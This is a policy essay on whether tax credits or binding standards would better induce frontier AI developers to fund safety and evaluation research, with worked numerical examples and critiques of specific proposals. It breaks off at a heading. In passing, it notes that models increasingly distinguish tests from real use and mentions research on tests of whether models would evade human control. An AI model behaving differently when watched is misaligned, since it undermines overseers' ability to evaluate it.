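# Tax credits and binding standards as ways to induce AI safety and evaluation research

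## Why developers may underinvest in safety research, and two ways to change that

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment research, which tries to make a system pursue the goals its designers intend, and the development of evaluations, which test what a system can do or how it behaves in order to judge its risk. Much of this work happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because they have the models and the computing power ("compute") needed to study them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known.

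A government that wants AI developers to do more safety research can make that research cheaper with a tax credit. It can also impose a binding standard, a legal requirement backed by penalties. Both policies rest on the claim that developers would otherwise do less safety research than would be best for society.

### Who bears the harm and who gets the findings

When an AI system causes harm, its developer usually bears only part of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that helps someone make non-consensual intimate images. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. Economists call such a cost to others an externality. A developer that ignores these costs will undervalue research that would prevent them.

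Liability law could narrow the gap by making developers pay for the harm they cause. But harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders and users, so Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether existing law is adequate. A company also cannot pay more than it can raise. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) expects that a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, would bankrupt several start-ups but not Alphabet or Microsoft. Trout thought this limit mattered less than competition and copying, and for the largest developers that view has held up. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a planned share sale.

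Developers may also underinvest because rivals can copy their findings. A developer pays the whole cost of a safety finding up front, and once it publishes the finding, rivals can use it for free. Keeping the finding secret would prevent this, but society gains most when every developer adopts it. The same reasoning supports public grants for basic research. The problem is less severe for the large share of safety work that refines established techniques, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, which firms have often funded themselves. Trout expects the shortfall in exploratory work, where the costs are high and the benefits spread widely. Much of that work remains to be done because some research areas are new. Trout dates both the evaluation of dangerous capabilities and AI control (ways of using a model safely when its developer does not trust it) to papers published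 in 2024.

Some safety work helps developers attract customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). A developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would also win customers in finance and other cautious industries. But work to prevent rare catastrophes gives no dependable advantage in the market, and it takes time that a rival may use to get ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made a pause conditional on what competitors do.

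Theory also suggests underinvestment, at least for the companies that build the underlying models. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that a model provider may underinvest because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites formal models of why racing developers neglect safety. Expert opinion is weaker evidence, but in a survey of machine-learning researchers that Trout cites, 70 percent wanted safety research to get more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part.

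A small example with invented numbers makes the problem easier to follow. A developer has five possible safety projects, each costing $10 million.

| Project | Worth to the firm ($m) | Worth to everyone else ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Fewer invented facts in answers | 14 | 2 |
| B. Misuse filters that business customers want | 11 | 5 |
| C. Cheaper automated testing | 9 | 8 |
| D. A method for reading a model's inner workings, which rivals will copy | 8 | 15 |
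| E. Tests of whether a model would evade human control | 4 | 40 |

The firm funds only A and B. C, D and E would each be worth more to society than they cost, but the firm would lose money on any of them. It would lose the most on E, the project that matters most to outsiders.

### What developers spend now

Most of the figures needed to judge how closely real developers resemble this firm are missing. In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article arguing for tax incentives, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that AI labs invest "tens to hundreds of times" as much in making systems powerful as in making them safe. That range is very wide, since safety would get about 5 percent of the combined total at 20 to 1 and about 0.3 percent at 300 to 1.

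Company accounts do not settle whether developers underinvest in safety research. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, but gives no figure for safety. Compute and infrastructure spending was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Compute spending does not show how much goes to safety, since a developer can use the same chips to serve customers, train a stronger model or study an existing one for dangerous behaviour. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, but that figure combines training, research compute, salaries and data without separating out safety.

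OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its foundation had committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion due within a year of March 2026. The resilience part covers independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. But the total also pays for work on curing disease, and the money comes from the foundation, so the figure can't be used to estimate the company's own safety research budget.

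Staff numbers are a slightly closer measure of investment in safety research. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) gave what she called a "rough estimate" in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* and compared safety roles to a rounding error. A second-hand summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, gives her count as about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. The summary also notes that the count leaves "safety" undefined, although alignment research, content moderation and policy are different jobs. The total includes the whole workforce, even sales and administration, so the 3.4 percent is not a share of research staff. It also would not match safety's share of spending if capability research, the work that makes models more powerful, uses more compute per person.

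In a 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research and to state how many full-time technical staff they had on each team. It defined technical safety research with examples such as dangerous-capability evaluations, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and AI control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and it described that team's work as immediate product safety.

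Publications are easier to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. These trends may reflect publishing habits more than research, because a product announcement and a two-year study each count as one item. A cross-post of the paper describes the link between the count and the real quantity of interest as dubious.

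Outsiders have made rough counts of safety staff and publications, using different definitions of safety, but have produced nothing comparable for money or compute. A company could perhaps produce better figures from its own records, but it would still have to decide which staff count as working on safety. When readers challenged *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count of people working in the field, its author replied that for some organisations he had guessed the fraction of staff who worked on safety. A tax office or regulator would have to settle the same question for every claim.

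### Lowering the price or fixing the amount

A tax credit is an amount subtracted from the tax a firm owes. With a 25 percent credit, each $10 million project in the example costs the firm $7.5 million. C and D now pay for themselves, but E still does not, so the firm's safety spending rises from $20 million to $40 million.

The government gives up $10 million in tax. Half of that goes to A and B, which the firm would have funded anyway. Additionality is the part of the rewarded or required research that would not have happened otherwise, and here it is $20 million out of $40 million. C and D together needed only $3 million to break even, so the other $7 million is profit for the firm. A real tax office cannot calculate additionality from the tax return because it sees only the $40 million, not what the firm would have done without the credit.

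A deduction reduces a firm's taxable income, so it is worth less than a credit of the same percentage. The forum post *Tax incentives for AI safety* outlines a version in which a company deducts a safety researcher's salary as usual and then deducts half of it again. On a $10 million project, the extra deduction reduces taxable income by $5 million. At the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent, that saves the firm $1.05 million, compared with $2.5 million from the credit. With the deduction, C would be just worth funding for the firm, but D would not.

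Neither helps much this year if the firm owes no tax. A refundable credit solves this by paying the firm in cash for any part of the credit it cannot use. This matters for AI because several developers have run large losses. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, even with $16.3 billion in revenue. Without a refund, a loss-making developer might carry the credit forward to a profitable year, but a lower tax bill later is a weaker reason to hire researchers now.

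An incremental credit pays only on spending above a baseline. With a baseline of $20 million, the firm claims the credit only for C and D, and the same new research costs the government $5 million instead of $10 million. The saving depends on how the baseline is set. If it is the previous year's spending, it rises to $40 million the following year, and the firm earns no credit for continuing the same programme.

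A spending floor, by contrast, requires the firm to spend a set amount whatever the return. If the law requires $40 million, the firm adds C and D and loses $3 million on them, and the government pays only for enforcement. A floor of $50 million also adds E. The firm's losses then total $9 million, borne by its shareholders or passed on to its customers, while everyone else gains $63 million from the three added projects. For a credit to induce the firm to fund E, the rate would have to be at least 60 percent, and the government would give up $30 million in tax. A floor of $20 million would change nothing, since the firm already spends that much.

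Competition between developers can be a reason to favor either binding standards or tax credits. A minimum standard that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of being more careful than rivals, which is attractive if developers will not act alone. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. But a national law may not bind foreign rivals. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel base their case for tax incentives on this problem. They argue that American policymakers reject rules that seem to hold back only American firms, and that a credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

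### Four kinds of binding standard

An input standard sets how much money, staff or compute a developer must put into safety. A spending floor is one example, and a law requiring developers to devote a set share of their compute to safety research would be another. OpenAI made a voluntary promise of this kind in 2023, for 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. Under an input standard the firm still chooses the projects, so it will start with the most profitable ones and, in the example, reach project E last.

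A procedure standard names the steps a developer must take. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Such a rule could require E directly. The firm would lose $6 million on it, outsiders would gain $40 million, and C and D would stay unfunded. The regulator would have to know in advance that E is the project worth requiring, which is hard in a field this young.

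A result standard specifies what a developer must achieve but not how. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, which was later amended, barred developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could comply by doing research, tightening access or holding the model back, so even a strict result standard may not lead to much research. Such a standard also requires a measure of risk that regulators can trust. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Scores on safety tests may also rise simply because a model has become more capable.

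California's 2025 frontier AI law sets a disclosure standard, requiring large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. It does not require any of the five projects, and relies on customers, investors, journalists and regulators to react to what they read. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, although some of the documents lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. The timing suggests that the deadlines prompted these publications, but the frameworks alone cannot show whether the deadlines also prompted research.

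### Which of the two is technology-neutral?

A policy is technology-neutral if it leaves the method to the firm. Regulation can be technology-neutral and a subsidy may not be, although people often pair a "technology-neutral subsidy" with "prescriptive regulation". New York's 2025 bill was a regulation that left the method open. A tax credit has to specify which spending qualifies. *Tax incentives for AI safety* suggests alignment research, cybersecurity and oversight mechanisms, and a statute with a list like that favours whatever is on it. The credit therefore steers firms, but it is less prescriptive than a mandatory procedure because they stay free to do other work.

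Lists of qualifying research also become outdated. Some researchers want AI systems that are safe by design or carry formal guarantees, and Trout expects these approaches to require scientific breakthroughs. A list based on today's methods could exclude them. The obvious remedy is a broad definition, such as any research intended to reduce harm from AI. A spending floor would need a definition as much as a tax credit does.

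Broad definitions encourage firms to relabel existing or unrelated spending so that it qualifies. Suppose the firm has a sixth project, F, which makes its model better at following long instructions. F costs $10 million, is worth $12 million to the firm, and would go ahead anyway as ordinary product development, but the firm books it as safety research. Under the 25 percent credit, the government loses another $2.5 million, but C and D still go ahead. Under the $40 million floor, the firm does less safety research. A, B and F already account for $30 million, so it adds C and drops D. A narrower definition would exclude F, but it would also exclude D if legislators wrote it before anyone had thought of D's method.

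## The 25 percent AI security tax credit proposed to Congress in 2025

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo released in March 2025 by the technology advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a tax credit for research on AI security and "responsible development". Its rate is 25 percent, the same as in the five-project example. The group wanted Congress to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation package, which became the tax law of July 2025. Axios reported that the group would press Republicans in particular. They had almost no interest in new AI regulation, so a financial incentive looked easier to sell to them.

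The July 2025 law does not appear to contain such a credit. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel were still arguing for tax incentives in 2026, which suggests that Congress had not enacted one by then, although members may have introduced bills that did not pass. Because there is no record of how developers respond to the credit, the proposal can be judged only on its design.

### The terms

To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before, publish the findings and maintain a public safety framework. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, and could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Federal Trade Commission on definitions and eligibility. The credit would expire after ten years. The group thought this would give firms enough time to plan while encouraging a review of whether the credit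 still suited the technology.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel explained the proposal on the group's behalf as a credit for developers of frontier models. The memo does not limit the credit to those developers, so as worded, a small start-up could also claim it. The memo also leaves open whether a developer could claim both the new credit and the existing federal research credit on the same dollar of spending. If so, the total subsidy would exceed 25 percent.

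### A credit worth $10 million or an exemption worth $2.1 million

Haykel illustrates the credit with an invented developer called Matrix, which earned $1 billion before tax in 2024 and spent $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel calls 25 percent of that spending, or $10 million, the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, but a $10 million exemption is worth less than a $10 million credit. At a 21 percent tax rate, Matrix would owe $210 million without either. A credit would reduce the bill by the full $10 million, to $200 million. An exemption would leave $990 million taxable and reduce the bill by only $2.1 million, to $207.9 million.

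The exemption would lower the price of safety research by about 5 percent. In the earlier example, a $10 million project would still cost almost $9.5 million, so the firm would not fund project C, worth $9 million to it, or D, worth $8 million. All of the relief would go to research the firm already wanted to do.

The proposal is better read as a true credit, since the memo and Axios both describe one and Haykel mentions the exemption only as an example of how to apply the credit. But a bill that followed his example literally would provide only about a fifth of the advertised incentive.

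### What the previous-year baseline would pay for

The Matrix example omits the company's 2023 spending, and the policy's cost depends heavily on that figure. Suppose it was $39 million. If exceeding the previous year's spending is only a condition for claiming the credit, Matrix receives 25 percent of the full $40 million, and the government gives up $10 million for $1 million of extra research. If the credit applies only to the increase, the government gives up $250,000.

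The wording fits the expensive version better, since both documents list the rule as a condition for claiming the credit, and Haykel calculates Matrix's credit on the whole $40 million. Yet he also writes that the rule ensures the credit encourages new investment instead of subsidising what already exists. Only a credit on the increase would do that, so Congress would have had to choose between the formula and its stated purpose.

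The two versions reward different spending patterns. Each developer in this table spent $40 million in the year before the credit began.

| Spending in years 1 to 4 ($m) | Four-year total ($m) | Credit on all spending ($m) | Credit on the increase ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| 40.1, 40.2, 40.3, 40.4 | 161 | 40.25 | 0.1 |
| 20, 60, 20, 60 | 160 | 30 | 20 |

A credit on all spending pays the second developer $40 million for $1 million of additional research. Both versions of the credit pay the third developer, even though it does no more research over the four years than the first. A company could deliberately produce this pattern by paying for two years of computing or data at once. Averaging the baseline over the previous three years would reduce the third developer's credit on the increase from $20 million to about $13 million, and fixing the baseline at $40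 million would reduce it to $10 million.

A credit on increases in spending also does little to reward lasting work. Suppose a developer with otherwise steady spending hires a safety team that costs $5 million a year and keeps it for the ten years of the scheme. The developer earns $1.25 million in the first year and nothing afterwards, because the team is then part of the baseline, so the credit covers 2.5 percent of the $50 million spent on the team.

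AI budgets grow so quickly that a developer can easily exceed its previous year's safety spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If a developer's safety spending grew at the same rate, it would rise from $100 million to about $384 million. The developer would receive $71 million from a credit on the increase, or $96 million from a credit on the whole amount, without giving safety any higher priority. If it halved safety's share of its budget, it would still qualify, because its safety spending would rise to $192 million.

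Congress could avoid this by paying only for safety spending above the previous year's *share* of the research budget. The tax service would then need reliable figures for both safety and total research, and developers barely have reliable figures for safety. Anthropic estimated that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety during one sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that the estimate relied on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool instead of by workload. If a developer with $10 billion of research compute a year relabeled 1 percent of it as safety, its safety spending would rise by $100 million on paper, earning a $25 million credit.

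### Developers that owe little or no tax

Matrix can use its credit because it has a large tax bill, which OpenAI probably lacks. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, based on accounts that Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* adds that OpenAI's losses deepened in the second quarter of 2026. An ordinary credit would be worth little to OpenAI until it becomes profitable.

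Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 overstates how far the company is from paying tax, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and those notes became more valuable as its valuation rose. Operating losses are a better guide. They add up to $12.3 billion from the start of 2023 to June 2026, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. In the last quarter of that period, Anthropic made its first operating profit, which Hindustan Times puts at close to $1 billion.

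US companies can carry tax losses forward and deduct them from later profits, but the deduction can cover at most 80 percent of a year's taxable income. If Anthropic earned $4 billion a year and had unused tax losses of $12.3 billion, a rough proxy for the actual figure, it could deduct $3.2 billion a year and would owe 21 percent of the remaining $800 million, or $168 million. The old losses would last almost four years, but Anthropic could still use an ordinary safety credit of up to about $168 million in each full year.

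The actual tax position could be quite different, because taxable profit is not the same as accounting profit. The charge on the notes probably isn't deductible, while employees' stock awards may bring a very large deduction when the company goes public. Any unused research credits from earlier years would also count against the same tax bill as a safety credit. Still, OpenAI probably needs a special arrangement more than Anthropic does. Google DeepMind doesn't need one, since its parent, Alphabet, makes large profits from other businesses. An ordinary credit would therefore give Alphabet the full discount immediately, while OpenAI would have to wait.

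Haykel deals with this in a footnote, which suggests that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers operating at a loss. He doesn't choose between them or explain how a tradeable credit would differ from a transferable one. The choice affects how much of the 25 percent reaches the developer. Consider a $10 million credit for a company that expects to owe no tax for four years:

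- An ordinary credit that the company carries forward is worth about $6.6 million today, if the company values money a year from now at 10 percent less a year. It is worth nothing if the company fails first.
- A transferable credit lets the company sell its tax saving to a profitable firm. If buyers pay 93 cents on the dollar, the developer gets $9.3 million now and the buyer keeps $700,000 for its trouble. The government loses the full $10 million.
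- A refundable credit pays the developer $10 million in cash.

A refundable credit is the most direct way to lower the cost of research, but the government may pay it before anyone has checked how the developer spent the money. With a transferable credit, the law could let the tax service reclaim an invalid credit from the buyer, which would give buyers a reason to check the developer's claims.

Even a refundable credit may have less effect than its rate implies. Anthropic has large cash reserves and enough money for safety researchers, but compute is harder to get. Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI alignment team that was promised a fifth of the company's compute, and the memo quotes him as saying that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Anthropic states in its prospectus that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity.

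When chips are scarce, a developer that uses them for safety research gives up other uses for them. Suppose an hour of compute costs $2 but is worth $4 to the developer in capability research. A 25 percent credit on the $2 returns 50 cents, only an eighth of what the developer gives up. The same problem arises with skilled researchers if their value to the company is well above their salary.

### Are the eight areas too broad?

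Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow the credit for research in eight areas:

- AI alignment, meaning ways to make systems follow human values
- AI safety, which covers robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- transparency, including interpretability
- AI security, meaning protection against adversarial attacks and unauthorised access
- AI governance, which covers oversight frameworks and risk management
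- bias and fairness
- data privacy
- human-AI collaboration, meaning effective ways for people and AI to interact

Most people in the field would consider the first three categories safety research. The others include much that companies do for ordinary commercial reasons. Developers protect their models from theft because the models are valuable, and their customers demand privacy. Project F, the earlier example of a model that follows long instructions better, could plausibly count as human-AI collaboration. Haykel's version of the fairness category covers methods for giving all users comparable benefits, so even improving a chatbot's Spanish might qualify.

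A broad definition of the areas is less likely to become outdated than a narrow list, and it can cover discrimination and privacy violations as well as catastrophes. But every area earns the same 25 percent, so developers would tend to expand the work that is already most profitable. Research on whether a model would evade human control would get no higher rate, even though it is further from being profitable.

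The list also doesn't include tests for dangerous capabilities by name in any of its eight areas, even though one of the group's two main examples of the problem involves evaluations. OpenAI reportedly rushed the safety evaluations of its GPT-4o model in 2024, and later found that the model exceeded the company's own standards for harmful persuasion. A developer would have to classify such tests as risk management or safety, and the tax service might not agree. Congress could name evaluations explicitly and set a higher credit rate for them and for alignment research than for privacy or product design.

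### Conditions attached to the money

The publication rule would help with the breadth of the list because a company that has found a commercially valuable way to improve its product may prefer to keep it secret and forgo the credit. The company loses less by publishing work with little market value. Publication also lets other developers use the findings. Haykel adds that outsiders could use the papers to judge whether the credit was producing meaningful research.

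How well this works depends on the exceptions. Developers could redact findings for security reasons, and some redactions would be sensible, since a paper on how to break a model's safeguards may help attackers. But a company could also use security as an excuse to withhold something valuable. The tax service would have to judge which redactions are justified, or get outside help to do so.

The second condition is a public framework explaining how the developer manages risk as its models become more capable. The memo calls this a Responsible Scaling Policy and lists seven elements, including risk assessment, incident response, human oversight and strategies to reduce bias. Haykel calls it a Preparedness Framework and lists eight. His main addition is a set of if-then commitments, which state what the developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. This is a substantial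 improvement, because a framework without such commitments can describe risks without binding the company to do anything. But neither version specifies what happens if the developer breaks its commitments after claiming the credit.

Both conditions resemble the disclosure standards described earlier, and the list of elements partly resembles a procedure standard. But they are not binding, because a developer can avoid them by not claiming the credit. How much the government can require therefore depends on how much the credit is worth. Matrix might accept conditions that cost it several million dollars in return for $10 million, but probably not in return for $250,000. Paying only for the increase would make the credit much better value for the government, but would also make it less effective at changing anything else developers do.

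The framework condition would also have required little of the largest developers. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had public frameworks when the group made its proposal, and California's law has since required large developers to have them. The condition would have most affected smaller companies without a framework, if the credit was large enough to make writing one worthwhile.

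## A safety credit modelled on the tax credit for rare-disease drugs

In *Racing to Safety*, Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, also propose a tax credit for safety research. They would add a reward for customers who buy safe AI systems, and take tax benefits back from developers whose systems prove unsafe. Arbel (2026) presents the proposal to a general audience in *Catalytic Regulation*, his term for any policy that steers AI companies with rewards instead of mandates and penalties. A leading model for the proposal is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, a US law that encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. Economists have studied the law's effects, so there is some evidence for judging the proposal.

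### Rewards for developers and buyers, and repayment after failures

Arbel's essay gives no rate for the research credit. A 2025 draft of the article, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, includes some of the eligibility rules (Eyal also publishes as Eyal-Cohen). According to the tax scholar Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, developers could claim the credit for alignment research, interpretability, testing against adversarial attacks and training staff in secure design. The categories would start broad, and officials would refine them as the field matured.

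The draft also proposed letting companies deduct safety spending sooner than usual. That option lost most of its value in July 2025, when Congress allowed companies to deduct all domestic research costs immediately. Congress could now favour safety research through the timing of deductions only by delaying them for capability research, which is the kind of burden the proposal is meant to avoid.

The Internal Revenue Service would check the claims. A summary of the draft on Arbel's website (2025) suggests that the agency could build on its experience with the general research credit, demand detailed safety documentation and use industry benchmarks as they emerge. Narotzki notes that tax officials may lack the expertise for this and need outside help.

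The buyer credit is meant to raise a developer's sales instead of lowering its costs. Arbel imagines a business choosing between two AI services, only one of which comes with a 10 percent tax credit on each token, the small unit of text by which developers charge. That service would hold a safety certificate covering, for example, its robustness to adversarial inputs and safeguards against autonomous misuse. The draft suggested using standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the International Organization for Standardization for the certificate.

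Suppose both services are priced at $100, and the certified one costs the business $90 after the credit. Its developer could raise the price to $105, and the business would still pay only $94.50. On $1 billion of sales, the extra 5 percent would bring in $50 million a year. If the certificate required project E from the earlier example, the tests of whether a model would evade human control, the developer would accept the $6 million loss on it. A research credit of 25 or 50 percent could not persuade the developer to run those tests.

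But a credit on sales is expensive. Customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If every purchase had qualified, a 10 percent credit would have cost $1.63 billion, enough to pay a 25 percent credit on $6.5 billion of safety research. The government also cannot control how buyers and developers split the money. Economists call this split incidence, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes it among the issues it assesses for AI taxes. And once every major developer has a certificate, none of them has a price advantage, and the government is just subsidising the use of AI. Arbel would update the requirements once or twice a year, which could restore the advantage if certifiers kept finding worthwhile requirements to add.

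Arbel also hopes that the buyer credit would influence foreign developers, whom American rules cannot easily reach. He points out that Korean appliance manufacturers, Japanese carmakers and Chinese solar-panel producers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. The comparison works better for paid AI services than for models that are free to download, because a buyer who pays nothing gets nothing from a percentage credit.

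Recapture means taking back a tax benefit a company has already received. In the draft, a significant safety failure would trigger it, and the revenue from penalties would pay for independent safety research and benchmarks. Its effect depends on which benefits a developer has to return. Suppose two developers cause the same harm. One has claimed $10 million a year in safety credits for five years, while the other has done no safety research and claimed no safety credits. If recapture applies only to safety credits, the first developer has to repay $50 million while the second owes nothing. A developer that foresaw this might not claim the credit. Recapturing general research credits as well would affect both companies.

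The draft also included tax surcharges for preventable safety risks, which could have applied to both developers without any recapture. In the published article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel list three mechanisms, which no longer include escalating penalties.

Recapture could also give developers a reason to hide failures. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper on third-party assessment, describes a "safe harbor" for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. They could receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. A recapture rule could reduce the incentive to hide failures by letting developers keep some of their credits on the same terms.

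Arbel would supplement the tax measures with priority in government purchasing and a presidential medal for about three organisations a year. His evidence that prestige motivates organisations is mixed. He notes that worksites in a voluntary federal safety programme have injury rates about 50 percent below their industry averages. But the programme admits only worksites with good safety records, so the gap does not show how much safer the programme made them.

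### Why start with a credit?

Arbel's case for the research credit has four steps:

1. Binding rules are politically unavailable in the United States, because policymakers see AI as a race with China.
2. Leading developers have plenty of money, but they allocate too little of it to safety.
3. A credit would change the decision about where to put the next team of engineers or the next cluster of chips.
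4. The resulting research would help regulators work out what to require later.

When Arbel wrote in April 2026, the first step was already truer of Congress than of the states. California had a frontier AI law, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act. Opinion in Washington was shifting too. After Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026), which rejected a purely hands-off approach. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner described voluntary commitments, including agreements to test models before launch, as the backbone of the administration's approach "until recently". By May, the computer scientist Stoica was arguing in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to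 commit crime* (2026) against regulating AI based on what it might be capable of.

So the political premise has weakened since Arbel wrote, at least for testing rules. It may still hold for a spending floor, which would interfere more with how companies run their research.

A tax credit is not easy to pass either, because Congress has to vote for it and give up revenue. Congress does not seem to have passed the credit proposed in 2025. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact* (2025) asked forecasters whether either country would introduce a tax incentive for passing an independent AI security audit. Recapture may be harder to pass than the credit because it takes money from companies, and Narotzki expects they may lobby against penalties or for weaker standards.

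Arbel does not rely only on rewards. AI Frontiers' *Yonathan Arbel*, a page listing his essays, includes one in which he argues that the government should have the power to pause AI. He also thinks a credit would be useful even if Congress were willing to regulate. He asks whether the country would be better off with these incentives than without them, which is the right question if nothing else can pass. If a standard could pass, Congress would also need to know whether the credit or the standard would produce more safety research for the money.

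### Moving the next team or cluster

The second step is easier to defend. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash and similar resources make it likely that the largest developers can afford more safety research. Arbel writes that OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute to its safety team, which ended up with only 1 to 2 percent. OpenAI had the chips but used them for other things.

A credit probably would not have changed that decision. In the earlier example, an hour of compute costs $2 and is worth $4 to the developer in capability research. With a 25 percent credit, the developer switches the hour to safety research only if that research is worth at least $3.50 to it. A 50 percent credit lowers the threshold to $3. Hours for which safety research is worth only $1 or $2 stay in capability research. The credit moves compute only when the developer already values the two uses almost equally, and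 a developer that promised its safety team 20 percent of its compute but gave it 1 or 2 percent probably did not.

Arbel would reply that small changes are valuable because the starting point is low. If safety research gets 1 percent of a developer's compute, moving one more percentage point to it doubles its share. This is a good argument for trying the credit, but it does not establish how high the rate would have to be.

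Rich developers care about research credits. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports OpenAI's request to change the rules for the general research credit. Companies can claim the credit for some payments to use another company's computers, but Treasury regulations require the other company to own and operate them. The dispute is over whether capacity that a developer reserves in a provider's data centre qualifies. A safety credit that copied the existing rules could leave out much of the compute that safety researchers need. OpenAI's lobbying shows that the credit is worth money to the company, but it would have reason to lobby even if it didn't intend to do more research.

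The benefit also has to reach the person who makes the decision. A company claims its credit on a tax return, often many months after it spent the money. The research director in Arbel's example faces the same prices as before unless the company passes the saving on to its research budgets. A developer could solve this by promising the safety team the value of the credit in advance, and Congress could make this a condition of claiming the credit.

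Any part of the credit that pays for research already under way is extra cash, which the developer can spend on capability research. Arbel doubts that developers would scheme to divert a modest subsidy when they already have every incentive to invest in capabilities. But Jensen (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled subsidies to developers and found that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, while subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often be harmful. A credit limited to safety research differs from the subsidies Jensen modelled, but the result is still a reason to keep payments for existing research small.

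### Learning what to require later

Arbel's fourth step starts from the fact that regulators do not yet know what to require, partly because safety scores often rise with general capability. Subsidised research could produce better tests and techniques, which legislators could then write into law. Courts could use them even sooner, because a practice that leading developers have adopted can help establish what counts as reasonable care in a negligence case.

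He supports this with the three-point seat belt, which Volvo made standard in 1959, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new cars. He also cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 to spread professional safety norms. Both show that companies can develop good practice before a regulator demands it. But neither started with a subsidy, and the nuclear operators already worked under a federal regulator that could shut down their plants.

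Regulators can learn only from research they can see, and federal law keeps tax returns confidential, so the documents a developer sends to the tax service would not normally reach a safety agency. Arbel accepts that, even with tax incentives, developers would have a reason to keep findings from their rivals. The publication rule proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would help, and requiring developers to share full results with a government testing body could cover findings too sensitive to publish.

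A developer may also avoid research that could lead to expensive requirements. If it discovers a test that its own model fails, regulators might make the test compulsory. A developer whose model passes would have less reason to avoid the research, since the requirement would burden its competitors. Regulators would therefore tend to learn from the credit's claimants about problems that the claimants already know how to solve. This is still useful, because every developer would then have to adopt those solutions, but regulators would need independent research to learn about other problems.

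### What the Orphan Drug Act offers

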